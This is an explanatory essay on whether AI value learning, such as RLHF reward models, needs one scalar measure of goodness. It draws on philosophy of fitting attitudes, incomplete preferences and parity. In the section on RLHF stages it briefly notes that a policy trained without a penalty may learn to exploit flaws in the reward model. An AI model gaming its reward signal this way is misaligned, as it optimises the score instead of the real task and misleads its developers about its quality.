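# Does value learning need a single measure of goodness, or can it represent attitudes and preferences directly?

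## What is in dispute when value is treated as one quantity?

Value learning is the task of inferring, from human behaviour, judgements or text, what an artificial intelligence (AI) system should pursue or respect. Researchers often describe it as an assistance game, a mathematical model in which a person and a machine helper share a goal that only the person knows. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, give the usual principles: the machine's sole objective is to satisfy the person's preferences, it starts out unsure what they are, and it ultimately learns about them from what the person does. In the standard version, the machine has to learn a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome one number.

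Some researchers doubt that value learning should look for one number per outcome. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that most work on fitting AI to human values uses preferences to stand in for values, then a utility or reward function to stand in for preferences, and that something is lost at both steps. A tradition in moral philosophy gives another reason for doubt. It holds, as the philosopher Rabinowicz writes in *Value*, that "to be valuable is to be a fitting object of a pro-attitude", meaning a favourable attitude such as desire, admiration, love or respect. If value depends on attitudes this different, it is unclear whether everything valuable has a place on one scale.

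### From comparisons to a trained model

For language models, the standard method of value learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides it into three stages. First, developers take a model trained to predict text and train it further on good examples of instructions and replies. Next, they have the model write several replies to the same prompt, ask people which reply is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgments. Finally, they train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

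*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) follows one comparison through the process. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a recent source. The user preferred the second reply. The training record consists of the prompt, the preferred reply and the other reply.

To build a reward model, developers commonly take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. A LLaMA model with seven billion parameters represents a prompt and reply internally as 4,096 numbers, and in the simplest design the new layer combines them into one score by taking a weighted sum. Training then adjusts the weights so that the scores predict the recorded choices as well as possible, usually under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance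 of choosing one reply over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding ten points to every score would therefore change no prediction, and Liu and colleagues conclude that comparisons can identify only differences in reward.

In the last stage, an algorithm adjusts the language model, now called the policy, to raise its average score. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the first-stage model. Without the penalty, the policy may learn to give replies that exploit flaws in the reward model. Developers usually repeat these stages and, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, keep revising the comparisons, the reward model and the safety rules.

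The comparisons used to train these systems give limited evidence of what people prefer. The same textbook notes that a recorded choice may not show how strongly the person preferred one reply. Benavoli and colleagues add that people comparing two replies usually have to pick one, and cannot answer that they are unable to rank them. Some methods do without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, for example, trains the policy on the comparisons in one step, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count it among the methods that still assume a reward or utility function behind people's preferences. Other methods, which the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls "general preference" methods, learn a function of the pair of replies instead of a score for each reply.

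### Preferences and their structure

A preference is an attitude that compares two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls it a subjective comparative evaluation, where "subjective" means that it belongs to some person or group. Most pro-attitudes need only one object. For example, a person can admire Isaac Newton without comparing him with anybody. The encyclopedia's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* also includes respecting something, being glad of it, taking pleasure in it and protecting it among favourable responses.

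Philosophers disagree about what a preference is. Many treat it as a disposition to choose: someone who prefers tea to coffee is disposed to take the tea when both are on offer. Rabinowicz (2011), in *Value Relations*, gives up this view, which he had earlier held in a qualified form, and proposes that to prefer one thing to another is to favour it more. One of his reasons is that people have preferences between things they cannot choose between. A listener may prefer Mozart to Haydn, but she can choose only whose music to play, not between the composers themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention another view, that a preference is a judgement that one option is better all things considered. The disagreement matters in practice because a system that learns from choices observes only the choices and has to infer any favouring or judging behind them.

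Two properties of preferences, completeness and transitivity, recur throughout the debate. A person's preferences are complete if, for every pair of options, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Standard decision theory assumes both properties. It also assumes that indifference is transitive, so someone who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, is also indifferent between A and C.

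Real people do not fully meet either assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thousand cups of coffee, each with one grain of sugar more than the last. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain may be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups and still clearly prefer the first cup to the last. The same entry illustrates incompleteness with a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. Two options are unranked when she prefers neither and is not indifferent between them. If she thought for longer or learned more, some of these gaps would close in only one way and others could close in several. A few may never close, because she has no common basis for comparing the advantages of the two options.

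### What a number on a scale can mean

An ordinal scale records only order. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, the scores 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences, and so do 100, 7 and −4. Any scores that give the preferred option the larger number will do, so the size of the gap between 100 and 7 has no meaning. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is also ordinal. It is based on observing which materials scratch which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* explains.

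On an interval scale, the sizes of differences are also meaningful. The difference between 41 °C and 43 °C equals the difference between 27 °C and 29 °C, and the two are still equal in Fahrenheit, where each is 3.6 degrees. The zero point is still a convention, so it makes no sense to call 40 °C twice as hot as 20 °C. An interval scale for preferences would let us ask whether a person prefers A to B more strongly than she prefers C to D.

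An ordinal scale, which only ranks things, may or may not reflect an underlying quantity. Scratch tests only rank minerals by hardness, but other tests measure hardness on much richer scales. Preferences may have an order without any such underlying quantity.

### Three claims about numbers

Disputes about value and numbers tend to conflate three claims. The quantity claim is that goodness is itself an amount, and a better option has more of it. The representation claim is that numbers can encode a person's preferences, so that the option she prefers always gets the higher number. The training claim is that the procedure for adjusting a model uses a number as its signal.

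A number can measure a quantity, encode an order, or measure error. A temperature measures a quantity that exists whether or not anyone prefers warm rooms to cold ones. A team's position in a league table encodes only an order, since the gap between first and second place may be one point or twenty. A training loss, the number that a learning algorithm is designed to reduce, measures error. When a developer trains a program to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, the loss falls as the program's guesses improve. The loss doesn't measure a property of the photographs or rank them by anyone's preferences.

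With value, too, a person can accept one claim without accepting the other. A hedonist, who thinks that goodness is the amount of pleasure, accepts the quantity claim. She can still allow that many people have gaps in their preferences, or prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No assignment of numbers can represent such preferences.

The reverse combination has been common in economics for about a century. Earlier economists largely agreed that people pursue pleasure and prefer whatever gives them more of it. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure such a quantity accurately, and proposed using only the order of people's preferences. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, then found ways to represent strengths of preference on an interval scale, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, they took the preferences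 as basic and built the numbers to reflect them. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang 2025) gives the example of a shopper who takes three apples and four oranges when she could have had five apples and two oranges for the same money. Any assignment of numbers that ranks the chosen bundle higher is a utility function for her, and it need not measure anything she feels.

The training claim can be true even when the other two are false. Suppose a developer wants a model to predict whether a person will say that she prefers the left option, prefers the right option, is indifferent, or cannot rank them. The developer can train the model with a single loss that counts its wrong predictions, so every training step uses one number, but no option ever receives a score. Using a scalar (a single real number) for training therefore doesn't determine what the trained model can represent.

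RLHF makes the claims easy to confuse because it uses the reward model's score in two ways. The score predicts comparisons, which relies on the representation claim, and then serves as the policy's training signal. Anyone who also reads the score as the amount of goodness in a reply has added the quantity claim without arguing for it. The word "reward" encourages this reading. Liu and colleagues introduce the reward as an unobserved measure of a reply's quality, but their method would work just as well if no such measure existed and the scores only summarised a pattern of choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find the same loose usage across the field, where "reward" can mean the intrinsic desirability of a state, a biological signal that promotes learning, or a device for marking out a goal.

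Engineers can also represent one part of a person's values with numbers and another with an order. For problems such as choosing a route, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a real-valued function to measure how well an option serves each value and an order relation to express the agent's value system as a whole.

### Four trips

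Suppose a person is considering two holidays. Option x is a trip to Australia, and x+ is the same trip with a bonus of 100 dollars. Option y is a trip to South Africa, and y+ is that trip with the same bonus. She prefers x+ to x and y+ to y, but she does not rank either version of the Australian trip against either version of the South African one.

| Pair | Her attitude |
|---|---|
| x+ and x | prefers x+ |
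| y+ and y | prefers y+ |
| x and y | unranked |
| x+ and y | unranked |
| x and y+ | unranked |
| x+ and y+ | unranked |

The example is adapted from one by Rabinowicz, which has a small discount instead of a bonus. He uses it to discuss which trips are better, whereas this version describes what one person prefers. In his example, the trips to different countries are on a par, meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good.

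Wang describes the usual check for whether the person is simply indifferent between the two countries, the small-improvement test. If she were indifferent between x and y, then, given transitivity, her preference for x+ over x would lead her to prefer x+ to y. She has no such preference, so she is not indifferent. She may not lack information either. Wang's main case is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, and who might have found neither option better even with a perfect forecast of what each would bring. A minority of philosophers reply that such choices are always hard because of something the chooser does not know. If they are right, the gap in the table is a gap in her self-knowledge, and a learner might be able to discover her hidden ranking. On Wang's view she has no such ranking, so a learner that reports one is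 mistaken.

A single score per trip cannot reproduce the table. Suppose x scores 10 and x+ scores 11. If y scores anything other than 10, either x or y ranks above the other. If y scores 10, x+ ranks above y. The nearest fit gives x and y one score and x+ and y+ a higher one. This still turns two of the four unranked pairs into preferences and the other two into ties, which a reader of the scores would take for indifference. Rabinowicz shows that replacing each score with a range of numbers does not help either.

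To represent this person's preferences among four trips, a learner would only need to store the six rows of the table. But she may consider a trip to Peru tomorrow, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a bare list of comparisons takes up a great deal of space and gives little or no guidance about new choices. A score for each option is compact and easy to extend, which is much of its practical appeal. Any replacement must be compact enough to use on trips she has never considered, and must distinguish "I like these equally" from "I cannot rank these". It may also need to record why each country attracts her, since two people could fill in the table identically for different reasons and then disagree about Peru.

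## What is goodness if it is defined by the attitudes that fit it?

According to the fitting-attitude analysis, a thing is good if it merits a favourable attitude. The idea is most plausible for particular values such as admirability, since an admirable person is one who merits admiration. Supporters extend the pattern to goodness in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places their view between primitivism and subjectivism. Primitivists, such as G. E. Moore, think that nothing more basic explains goodness. Subjectivists think that a thing is good because people do favour it, or would if they knew all the facts. On the fitting-attitude analysis, attitudes can be mistaken, so a fraud is not admirable even if a whole town admires him.

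### From right love to reasons

The analysis goes back at least to a lecture that Franz Brentano gave to the Vienna Law Society in 1889. Brentano (1902), in *The Origin of the Knowledge of Right and Wrong*, calls a thing good when it is right to love it, just as he calls a thing true when it is right to affirm it. By "love" he means any favourable feeling. Loving a thing does not show that it is good, since a miser may come to love money for its own sake out of habit. But Brentano thinks that we experience our love of understanding as right. He thinks creatures who loved error and hated insight would be absurd, whereas creatures who disliked our food would merely have different tastes. In a review also called *The Origin of the Knowledge of Right and Wrong*, Moore (1903) objected to Brentano's account of where the idea of good comes from, arguing that experiencing love could not give us the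 idea unless we also perceived that the love is right.

*The Strike of the Demon* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 2004) traces the idea from Brentano to A. C. Ewing, who in 1947 defined "good" as "fitting object of a pro attitude". Ewing's pro-attitudes included choice, desire, liking, pursuit, approval and admiration. He meant that a fitting attitude is one we ought to have, though not always as a moral duty. Pleasure is good, for instance, but it is not obvious that we have a moral duty to favour it. He later wrote that an attitude is fitting when its object provides reasons for it.

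T. M. Scanlon revived the approach in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), apparently without drawing on this older tradition. On his "buck-passing" account, to be valuable is to have other properties that give people reasons to respond favourably. If a friendship brings happiness, the happiness is a reason to value it, and the friendship's goodness is not a further reason. The account is called "buck-passing" because it passes the job of supplying reasons from goodness to the properties that make the thing good. Some later philosophers count goodness as a reason too, but one that adds no weight to the others. Either way, a score for how good something is could at most summarise the reasons for favouring it.

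### Fittingness and attitude

*How Valuable Is It?* (Andersson and Green Werkmäster 2020) divides the analysis into an attitudinal component and a normative component. The attitudinal component is the kind of response, such as admiration or contempt, and it determines whether the value is positive or negative. The normative component is whether that response is fitting, required, permissible or supported by reasons. For example, a reader who understands a novel but doesn't admire it is making a mistake if admiration is required, but not if it is only permissible.

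Philosophers who define goodness by fitting attitudes disagree about what explains how good a thing is. Brentano rejected the idea that a better thing merits more intense love. He argued that people would then have to check, before delighting in one good thing, how much of their limited emotional strength other good things deserved. He concluded that one thing is better than another when it is right to prefer it. But a preference alone doesn't show whether either thing is good, since it can be fitting to prefer a headache to a broken leg.

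Moore thought "better" should mean "more worthy of love", not "worthy of more love", so that degrees of goodness would come from degrees of worthiness, the normative part of the analysis. This is possible only if fittingness comes in degrees. Some versions of the analysis make fittingness all or nothing, and Andersson and Green Werkmäster compare this kind of fittingness to winning a race. If Usain Bolt wins two races, he has not won either to a greater degree, even if he ran faster in one.

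Andersson and Green Werkmäster hold that how valuable a thing is depends on how intense the fitting attitude is. In their example, it is very fitting to admire Ann a little and merely fitting to admire Beth a great deal. If the degree of value depended on how fitting the attitude is, Ann would be more admirable, which seems wrong. They think the degree of fittingness instead determines how far the balance of reasons could shift before a thing stopped being valuable. They also point out that supporters of the fitting-attitude view already distinguish kinds of value by varying the attitude. A thing is valuable as an end if it is fitting to favour it for its own sake, and as a means if it is fitting to favour it for its effects.

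### Admiring, loving, respecting and using

Some versions of the analysis define every kind of value by one attitude, usually desire or preference. Others match different attitudes to different values, so that the desirable merits desire, the lovable merits love and the trustworthy merits trust. Something can have one of these values without another. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen observe, for example, that it may be fitting to admire a courageous man but not to like him. One object can also merit several responses, as when a piece of antique Chinese porcelain may deserve admiration, protection and care.

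Elizabeth Anderson developed this pluralism in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). She holds that to value something is to have a complex of positive attitudes towards it, and that to judge it good is to judge that it is properly valued. Respect, love and use are distinct ways of valuing. A carpenter who uses a hammer values it for what it does for her, and loses nothing if she exchanges it for a better one. If she were equally willing to exchange a friend for a more amusing one, she would be valuing him in the wrong way, and valuing him more intensely in that way would not correct the mistake. Respecting a stranger may mean leaving him alone. Several supporters of the analysis, including Anderson, deny that desire is the fitting response to everything of value, and one might think that the fitting response to persons is respect instead.

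Scanlon adds that valuing a thing does not always mean promoting it, that is, bringing about as much of it as possible. Someone who betrayed one friend to make several new ones would increase the number of friendships, but this would not show that she valued friendship. On his view, understanding a thing's value often requires knowing how to value it, and the way to value a friendship may differ from the way to value a piece of music. Brentano, by contrast, held that the right end in life is to promote the good as far as possible, in one's family, one's country and even the distant future. The fitting-attitude analysis is compatible with both positions.

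Someone who defends scoring outcomes can accept Scanlon's verdict on the false friend by counting her betrayal as a bad part of the outcome. Some moral theorists go further and rank outcomes differently for each person, so that the best outcome relative to her may be one in which she stays loyal to her own friend. Critics ask what "best relative to her" could mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that these theorists have answered with the fitting-attitude analysis, on which one outcome is better relative to her if she has reason to prefer it. So Scanlon's example counts against scoring outcomes by how many friendships they contain, but not against every way of scoring them.

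### Does the analysis rule out a scale?

The definition alone does not rule out a single scale of goodness. Suppose that desire is the only relevant attitude and that exactly one degree of desire is fitting for each thing. If a concert merits desire to degree 6, and a walk and a nap each merit it to degree 4, the concert is better than the walk, and the walk and the nap are equally good. Any two things can be ranked this way, because any two degrees are either equal or one is higher. If the differences between degrees are also meaningful, as they are with temperature, it makes sense to ask how much better the concert is. Goodness would then be a quantity, the amount of desire that a thing merits.

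A hedonist could accept all of this and add that only pleasure merits desire for its own sake. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen are pluralists, but they insist that an analysis of value should not rule out hedonism in advance. Orsi and Garcia (2021), in *The explanatory objection to the fitting attitude analysis of value*, likewise require the analysis to be neutral about what is valuable. Opponents of a single scale therefore need a premise beyond the analysis itself.

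Pluralists could add that different things merit different attitudes. Suppose Ruth merits more admiration than Sam, and Sam merits more love than Ruth. The two attitudes rank them in opposite orders, which leaves open who is better overall. But a single scale is still possible. Andersson and Green Werkmäster suggest that if intensity is how strongly an attitude is felt, many attitudes might share one scale, on which even mild hatred would be fairly intense. They allow that some attitudes may have no place on it. A defender of one measure could also say that exactly one overall preference is fitting once love and admiration are both taken into account. To rule out a single scale, a pluralist has to deny both that the attitudes share a scale of intensity and that one overall ranking is always required.

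On Moore's approach, one could compare how fitting different attitudes are, which might seem to supply a common measure more easily. Rabinowicz suggested to Andersson and Green Werkmäster that this would make hard comparisons too easy. To compare a painting with a stranger's help, one would only have to ask whether admiration for the painting is more fitting than gratitude to the stranger. Andersson and Green Werkmäster are not sure that the objection succeeds, but they think defenders of Moore's approach have to answer it.

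Alternatively, several degrees of one attitude may be permissible. Suppose that a person may desire a trip to the sea to any degree from 4 to 6, and a trip to the mountains to any degree from 5 to 7. One traveller may prefer the sea and another the mountains, and neither is mistaken. Scoring the trips at their midpoints, 5 and 6, would wrongly rank the mountains higher for everyone. Each traveller may still have exact desires, which one number per trip could represent. The permissibility of different degrees therefore counts against a single scale of goodness, but it doesn't show that any individual's preferences can't be represented by numbers. Rabinowicz's account of parity starts from permissible preferences of this kind.

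Finally, attitudes may have degrees but no exact amounts. A woman can love one brother more than another without loving him 1.3 times as much. Brentano made the same point about pleasure, mocking the idea that the pleasure of a cigar, increased 127 or 1,077 times, would equal that of a Beethoven symphony. If he is right, even a hedonist cannot measure pleasures as one measures lengths. But if any two degrees of love can be compared, one can still rank the members of a family and number the ranks. The numbers would record only the order, and the differences between them would have no meaning.

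This tradition also offers support for a common measure. Brentano admitted that he could not tell whether an act of insight or an act of noble love was better in itself, but he rejected the claim that one act of noble love outweighs all scientific insight. He argued that each insight is a finite good, so the sum of enough insights must exceed the value of the love. This assumes that both kinds of good add up on a common scale, even though nobody can tell where each good falls on it. A pluralist would dispute that assumption, because two finite goods share a scale only if they are amounts of the same thing.

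Andersson and Green Werkmäster find it intuitive that whatever has value has a certain amount of it, and they do not want to accept that some values are incommensurable, meaning they share no common measure. Where people cannot say how valuable a thing is, its exact value may be vague. They also note that degrees of value are useful in practice, because a person choosing between two good options wants to know how good each is. People do choose between friendship, money and knowledge, often with good reason, and a common measure would explain how they can. But they might also choose by judging each case, so these choices are only weak evidence for such a measure.

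### The demon's threat

The best-known objection to the analysis concerns reasons of the wrong kind. Suppose a demon will torture you unless you admire him. You seem to have a good reason to admire him, but he is not admirable. If being valuable just meant that there are reasons for a favourable attitude, his threat would make him valuable. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson give a more ordinary example of the same difficulty, in which a rich and generous friend will stop giving you presents if he suspects you of envy. You have a good reason not to envy him, yet his possessions are just as enviable as before.

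One reply is that the threat is a reason only to want to admire the demon, or to make yourself admire him if you can, and not a reason to admire him. Some who reply this way add that something is a reason for an attitude only if a person could hold the attitude for that reason. Mark Schroeder's example of Nate is a problem for this requirement. Nate loves successful surprise parties and hates unsuccessful ones. If a surprise party is waiting for him next door, that seems to be a reason for him to want to go there, but he cannot want to go for that reason, because learning of the party would spoil the surprise.

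Another reply uses Derek Parfit's distinction between reasons that come from the object of an attitude and reasons that come from the benefits of having it, and counts only the first kind. But the demon's readiness to torture people who do not admire him is a fact about the demon, so it seems to be a reason of the first kind. Many philosophers therefore return to fittingness, the notion that Brentano and Ewing used. The threat may make admiration useful, and perhaps even something you ought to feel, but the demon still does not merit it. This reply gives the right answers but leaves fittingness unexplained, and Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen doubt that such an appeal is informative. It also means giving up Scanlon's version of the analysis, which uses reasons alone.

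The distinction applies to recorded preferences too. Suppose a company hires people to compare chatbot replies and pays them a bonus for choosing long ones. The bonus gives them a reason to choose long replies, but it doesn't make those replies better. Methods for learning people's values and attitudes from their choices therefore need some evidence of why people made those choices.

Friendship raises a related problem. Suppose that you can save either your friend or a stranger from drowning, and that the two outcomes are equally good. It still seems fitting for you to prefer that your friend be saved. If an outcome is better whenever it is fitting to prefer it, the analysis wrongly implies that saving your friend is better. Jonas Olson replies that friendship gives you a reason for the preference without making it fitting. That is harder to believe than the same claim about the demon, since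 a friend seems to merit partiality. Others make betterness relative to each person, which most philosophers reject. If partial preferences are fitting, then a person's preferences, even if all of them are fitting, would not show what is better from everyone's point of view.

### Is the definition circular?

W. D. Ross argued in 1939 that to admire something is partly to think it good. On that view, defining "good" as "worthy of admiration" is circular. Ewing replied that people admire things for their particular qualities. A person may admire a firefighter for going back into a burning house without first judging that going back was good. They may make that judgement later because of their admiration, or not make it at all.

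A harder question is what all pro-attitudes have in common. Admiring something is a favourable response to it, while examining it is not. Explaining this difference by saying that valuable things merit admiration would make the analysis circular again. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen consider whether every favourable response contains some desire or liking, but suspect that the responses may share only a family resemblance. In that case, they suggest, the analysis may only provide a way to define particular values, such as the admirable in terms of admiration and the desirable in terms of desire. People can use these definitions because they already know the attitudes. The analysis would not define value in general or give any reason to think that admirability and desirability are amounts of the same thing.

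Some philosophers, including David Wiggins, accept that the analysis is circular but argue that it is still informative. Ludwig Wittgenstein compared Ewing's definition to a ball made out of three lumps of mud, because he thought "good", "right" and "admire" were all vague. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answer that it is worth learning that the three concepts have to fit together.

### What explains value, and what explains fit

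Orsi and Garcia object that goodness and fittingness have different explanations, which would be impossible if being good simply were being a fitting object of a favourable attitude. Just as whether a glove fits depends on the glove as well as the hand, admiration fits a great work of art and anger does not partly because of what admiration and anger are. Perhaps admiration disposes people to protect and preserve a thing, and anger disposes them to do the opposite. Goodness seems to need no such explanation. If two worlds differ only in that one is more beautiful, its beauty is enough to explain why it is better, without any mention of the nature of preference.

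A supporter of the analysis could follow Olson in denying that the nature of the attitude helps to explain fit, and say that only the object's qualities explain it. Orsi and Garcia find this implausible, because the same qualities of a painting make admiration fitting but not anger. They also consider the reply that the nature of admiration only enables the painting's qualities to make it good. Some philosophers similarly think that pleasure makes an experience good only if it is morally permissible. Orsi and Garcia think this reply would commit the analysis to a contested view about what makes things good, so the analysis would no longer be neutral.

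The objection is strongest against the claim that being good is the same as meriting favour, or is completely explained by it. It does not refute the weaker claim that things are good exactly when they merit favour, which would be enough for a learner to treat fitting attitudes as a guide to value. Supporters could also limit the analysis to values such as the admirable and the enviable, which plainly involve attitudes. Orsi and Garcia reply that this would make the analysis close to trivial, since "admirable" already means worthy of admiration. The restriction would also leave goodness in general without an account, and a separate account could treat it as a quantity.

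## How can attitudes rank options without a common measure?

If several degrees of desire for each trip are permissible, two travellers can prefer different trips without either being mistaken. On the fitting-attitude analysis, neither trip is then better, but they need not be equally good. Chang (2002) argues in *The Possibility of Parity* that two things can instead be on a par, as the trips to Australia and South Africa were in Rabinowicz's example.

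Chang's main example is whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Each was more creative in some respects, and neither seems more creative overall. Most philosophers assume that if the two are comparable, either one was more creative or they were equally creative. Chang calls this the Trichotomy Thesis and thinks it appeals to people partly because they treat values like lengths, where either one is greater or the two are equal.

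People can easily rank some things without a common measure. *Hard Choices* (Chang 2017) gives the example of a slice of apple pie and a lifetime achievement. No unit measures what each adds to a person's well-being, but the achievement plainly adds more. The dispute is about pairs such as Mozart and Michelangelo, where no ranking is obvious.

### The small-improvement argument

Suppose you taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. You add whipped cream to the pie. It now tastes better than the plain pie did, but still not better than the sorbet. If the plain pie and the sorbet had been equally tasty, anything tastier than the pie would also have been tastier than the sorbet. So the plain pie is neither tastier than the sorbet, nor less tasty, nor equally tasty. The statistician Leonard Savage used a similar test in 1954 to tell preference from indifference,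 but Chang uses it to reach a conclusion about value.

The improvement has to make the option better in the respect being compared. A bonus of 100 dollars makes a trip a better bargain, but it may not make it a better holiday. If the improvement meets this condition, the argument's logic is hard to fault, and critics usually question the judgements it relies on.

One reply is that the sorbet may be slightly tastier, or the two exactly equal, and you cannot tell. Chang answers that you have authority over how things taste to you now, within a margin of error. If the difference the cream makes falls within that margin, you can add more. People have less authority over which career would be better for them, but she argues that practical certainty is enough there. Someone who thinks she turned off the kitchen lights may be sure enough to carry on to work, though she would need to be surer if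 the question were whether she had left her baby in the car. In the same way, a person choosing between careers can be sure enough that neither is better and that they are not equally good.

The dessert example is persuasive because the taster has so little left to discover about the desserts. There is much more to discover about careers, so a person could be practically certain that neither career was better and still be wrong. A small hidden difference between them might not change how she feels. The argument therefore makes it plausible that none of the three usual relations holds between some pairs of options, but it doesn't show that this is true in any particular hard choice. Chang agrees that some choices are hard only because people lack information.

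### Vagueness and the chain of sculptors

John Broome proposed that these cases are vague. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and "more creative than" may have borderline cases too. *Heaps and Chains* (Elson 2014) explains that this could happen if there are several acceptable ways to weigh the features that make someone creative. Mozart may be more creative on some weightings and Michelangelo on others, and they may tie on a few. One of the three relations then definitely holds, but it is indefinite which one. The pair may still be a borderline case after a small improvement to one of them, so the small-improvement argument alone cannot rule out vagueness, as Chang concedes.

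Chang thinks other considerations count against the appeal to vagueness. People can settle a merely borderline case by stipulation. A barber who offers a discount to bald customers can decide that a certain man counts as bald, which leaves nothing more to find out. But if somebody stipulates that Mozart was more creative, how the two artists compare seems as open a question as before. In *Hard Choices*, Chang adds that if it were indefinite what a person should do, she could always rationally settle the matter arbitrarily, and the choice would no longer be hard. A defender of vagueness could answer that such choices feel hard because so much depends on them. That answer works better for careers than for desserts, although choosing between the desserts is not very hard.

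If vagueness is not the explanation, Mozart and Michelangelo might still be incomparable. Chang's "chaining argument" aims to show that they are not. She imagines Talentlessi, a dreadful sculptor. Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. She then imagines a series of sculptors from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, each slightly more creative than the last in a single respect. According to Chang, one such small change cannot make a comparable pair incomparable. If so, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Since neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and they were not equally creative, some fourth relation must hold between them.

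Elson objects that the argument resembles a familiar fallacy, which says that a person with one pound is not rich, and one more pound never makes anyone rich, so a person with a million pounds is not rich. This reasoning fails because "rich" is vague, and "comparable with Mozart" may be vague as well. Talentlessi could be definitely comparable with Mozart, and Michelangelo definitely incomparable with him, with no exact point in the series where comparability ends. Chang's case against vagueness doesn't cover this possibility, because it concerns whether "better" is vague, not whether "comparable" is. If "comparable" is precise, Elson thinks the argument either assumes its conclusion or gives opponents no reason to accept it.

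His objection seems right, and it leaves the chaining argument much weaker than the small-improvement argument. But it doesn't show that parity is impossible. Rabinowicz also notes the resemblance to the fallacy, and he tries only to explain what parity would be.

Chang herself explains parity by differences in value, which can have a size and can favour one side. The difference in taste between sorbet and a saucer of mud is large and favours the sorbet. The difference between the sorbet and itself is zero. She says the difference between the sorbet and the pie is greater than zero but favours neither, because the two pleasures are so unlike in quality. On this account, differences in value still have sizes, though perhaps not sizes that any unit could measure. A sceptic will ask what this difference is, beyond the fact that sorbet and pie taste different. Defining parity by permissible preferences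 avoids the question.

### Gert's intervals

Joshua Gert suggested such a definition in 2004. On his view, one thing is better than another if rationality requires people to prefer it. If rationality permits people to prefer either, the two may be on a par. According to Rabinowicz, earlier philosophers in the fitting-attitude tradition had considered only which preferences people ought to have, while Gert also considered which preferences they are permitted to have.

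Gert represented each option by an interval of permissible preference strengths. Suppose a person may permissibly favour a concert with any strength from 10 to 40, and a play with any strength from 5 to 30. She may favour the concert at 30 and the play at 10, or the reverse, so neither is better. If the play's interval ran only from 5 to 9, even the weakest permissible preference for the concert would be stronger than the strongest for the play, so the concert would be better. Under Gert's Range Rule, one option is better than another exactly when the bottom of its interval is above the top of the other's.

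The rule fails on the four trips. Suppose that x+ (Australia with the bonus) is better than x, that y+ (South Africa with the bonus) is better than y, and that no trip to one country is better than any trip to the other. Let x have the interval from 10 to 20. The interval for x+ must start above 20, so let it run from 21 to 31. The interval for y must overlap both, so let it run from 15 to 25. But the interval for y+ must start above 25, which puts it entirely above the interval for x. The rule therefore makes y+ better than x, which contradicts the assumption that no trip to one country is better than any trip to the other.

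No other choice of numbers would help, as Rabinowicz (2007), in *Modeling parity and incomparability*, proves. Write min for the bottom of an interval and max for its top. Since x+ is better than x and y+ is better than y, the Range Rule requires:

min(x+) > max(x) and min(y+) > max(y).

The tops of the intervals for x and y are numbers, so one of them is at least as high as the other.

- If max(x) ≥ max(y), then min(x+) > max(x) ≥ max(y), and x+ is better than y.
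- If max(y) ≥ max(x), then min(y+) > max(y) ≥ max(x), and y+ is better than x.

Either way, a trip to one country beats a trip to the other.

The rule is too strict. Someone lukewarm about Australia may favour the trip with the bonus less than a keen person favours the trip without it, but each of them should still favour the trip with the bonus more than the plain one. Rabinowicz suggests that if the plain trip's interval runs from 10 to 30, the interval for the trip with the bonus should run from about 11 to 31.

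One could therefore relax the rule and call an option better when both ends of its interval are higher. But a person would then be permitted to favour the plain trip at 25 and the trip with the bonus at 15, and so to prefer the worse trip. An interval limits how strongly she may favour each option separately, but not which strengths she may combine. Rabinowicz also describes six options, differing in three good features, that even the relaxed rule cannot represent.

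Gert's intervals also have trouble representing equal goodness and incomparability. Two different options are equally good only if both intervals are the same single point, which would make equal goodness very rare. An option could be incomparable with another only if one of them had no permissible strengths, and that option would then be incomparable with everything. Chang (2005), in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, likewise argues that intervals of value cannot represent parity, and gives a mathematical proof.

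### Permissible rankings

Rabinowicz starts instead with whole rankings of the options, only some of which are permissible. One option is better than another if it comes higher in every permissible ranking. Two options are equally good if every permissible ranking places them level. Two options are on a par if one permissible ranking puts the first higher and another puts the second higher. A permissible ranking may also leave two options unranked relative to each other, and they are incomparable if every permissible ranking does this.

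Someone drawn to Australia could rank the four trips x+, x, y+, y, from best to worst, and someone drawn to South Africa could rank them y+, y, x+, x. Both people rank each trip with the bonus above the same trip without it, but they disagree about every pair of trips to different countries. If these are the only permissible rankings, x+ is better than x, y+ is better than y, and every other pair is on a par.

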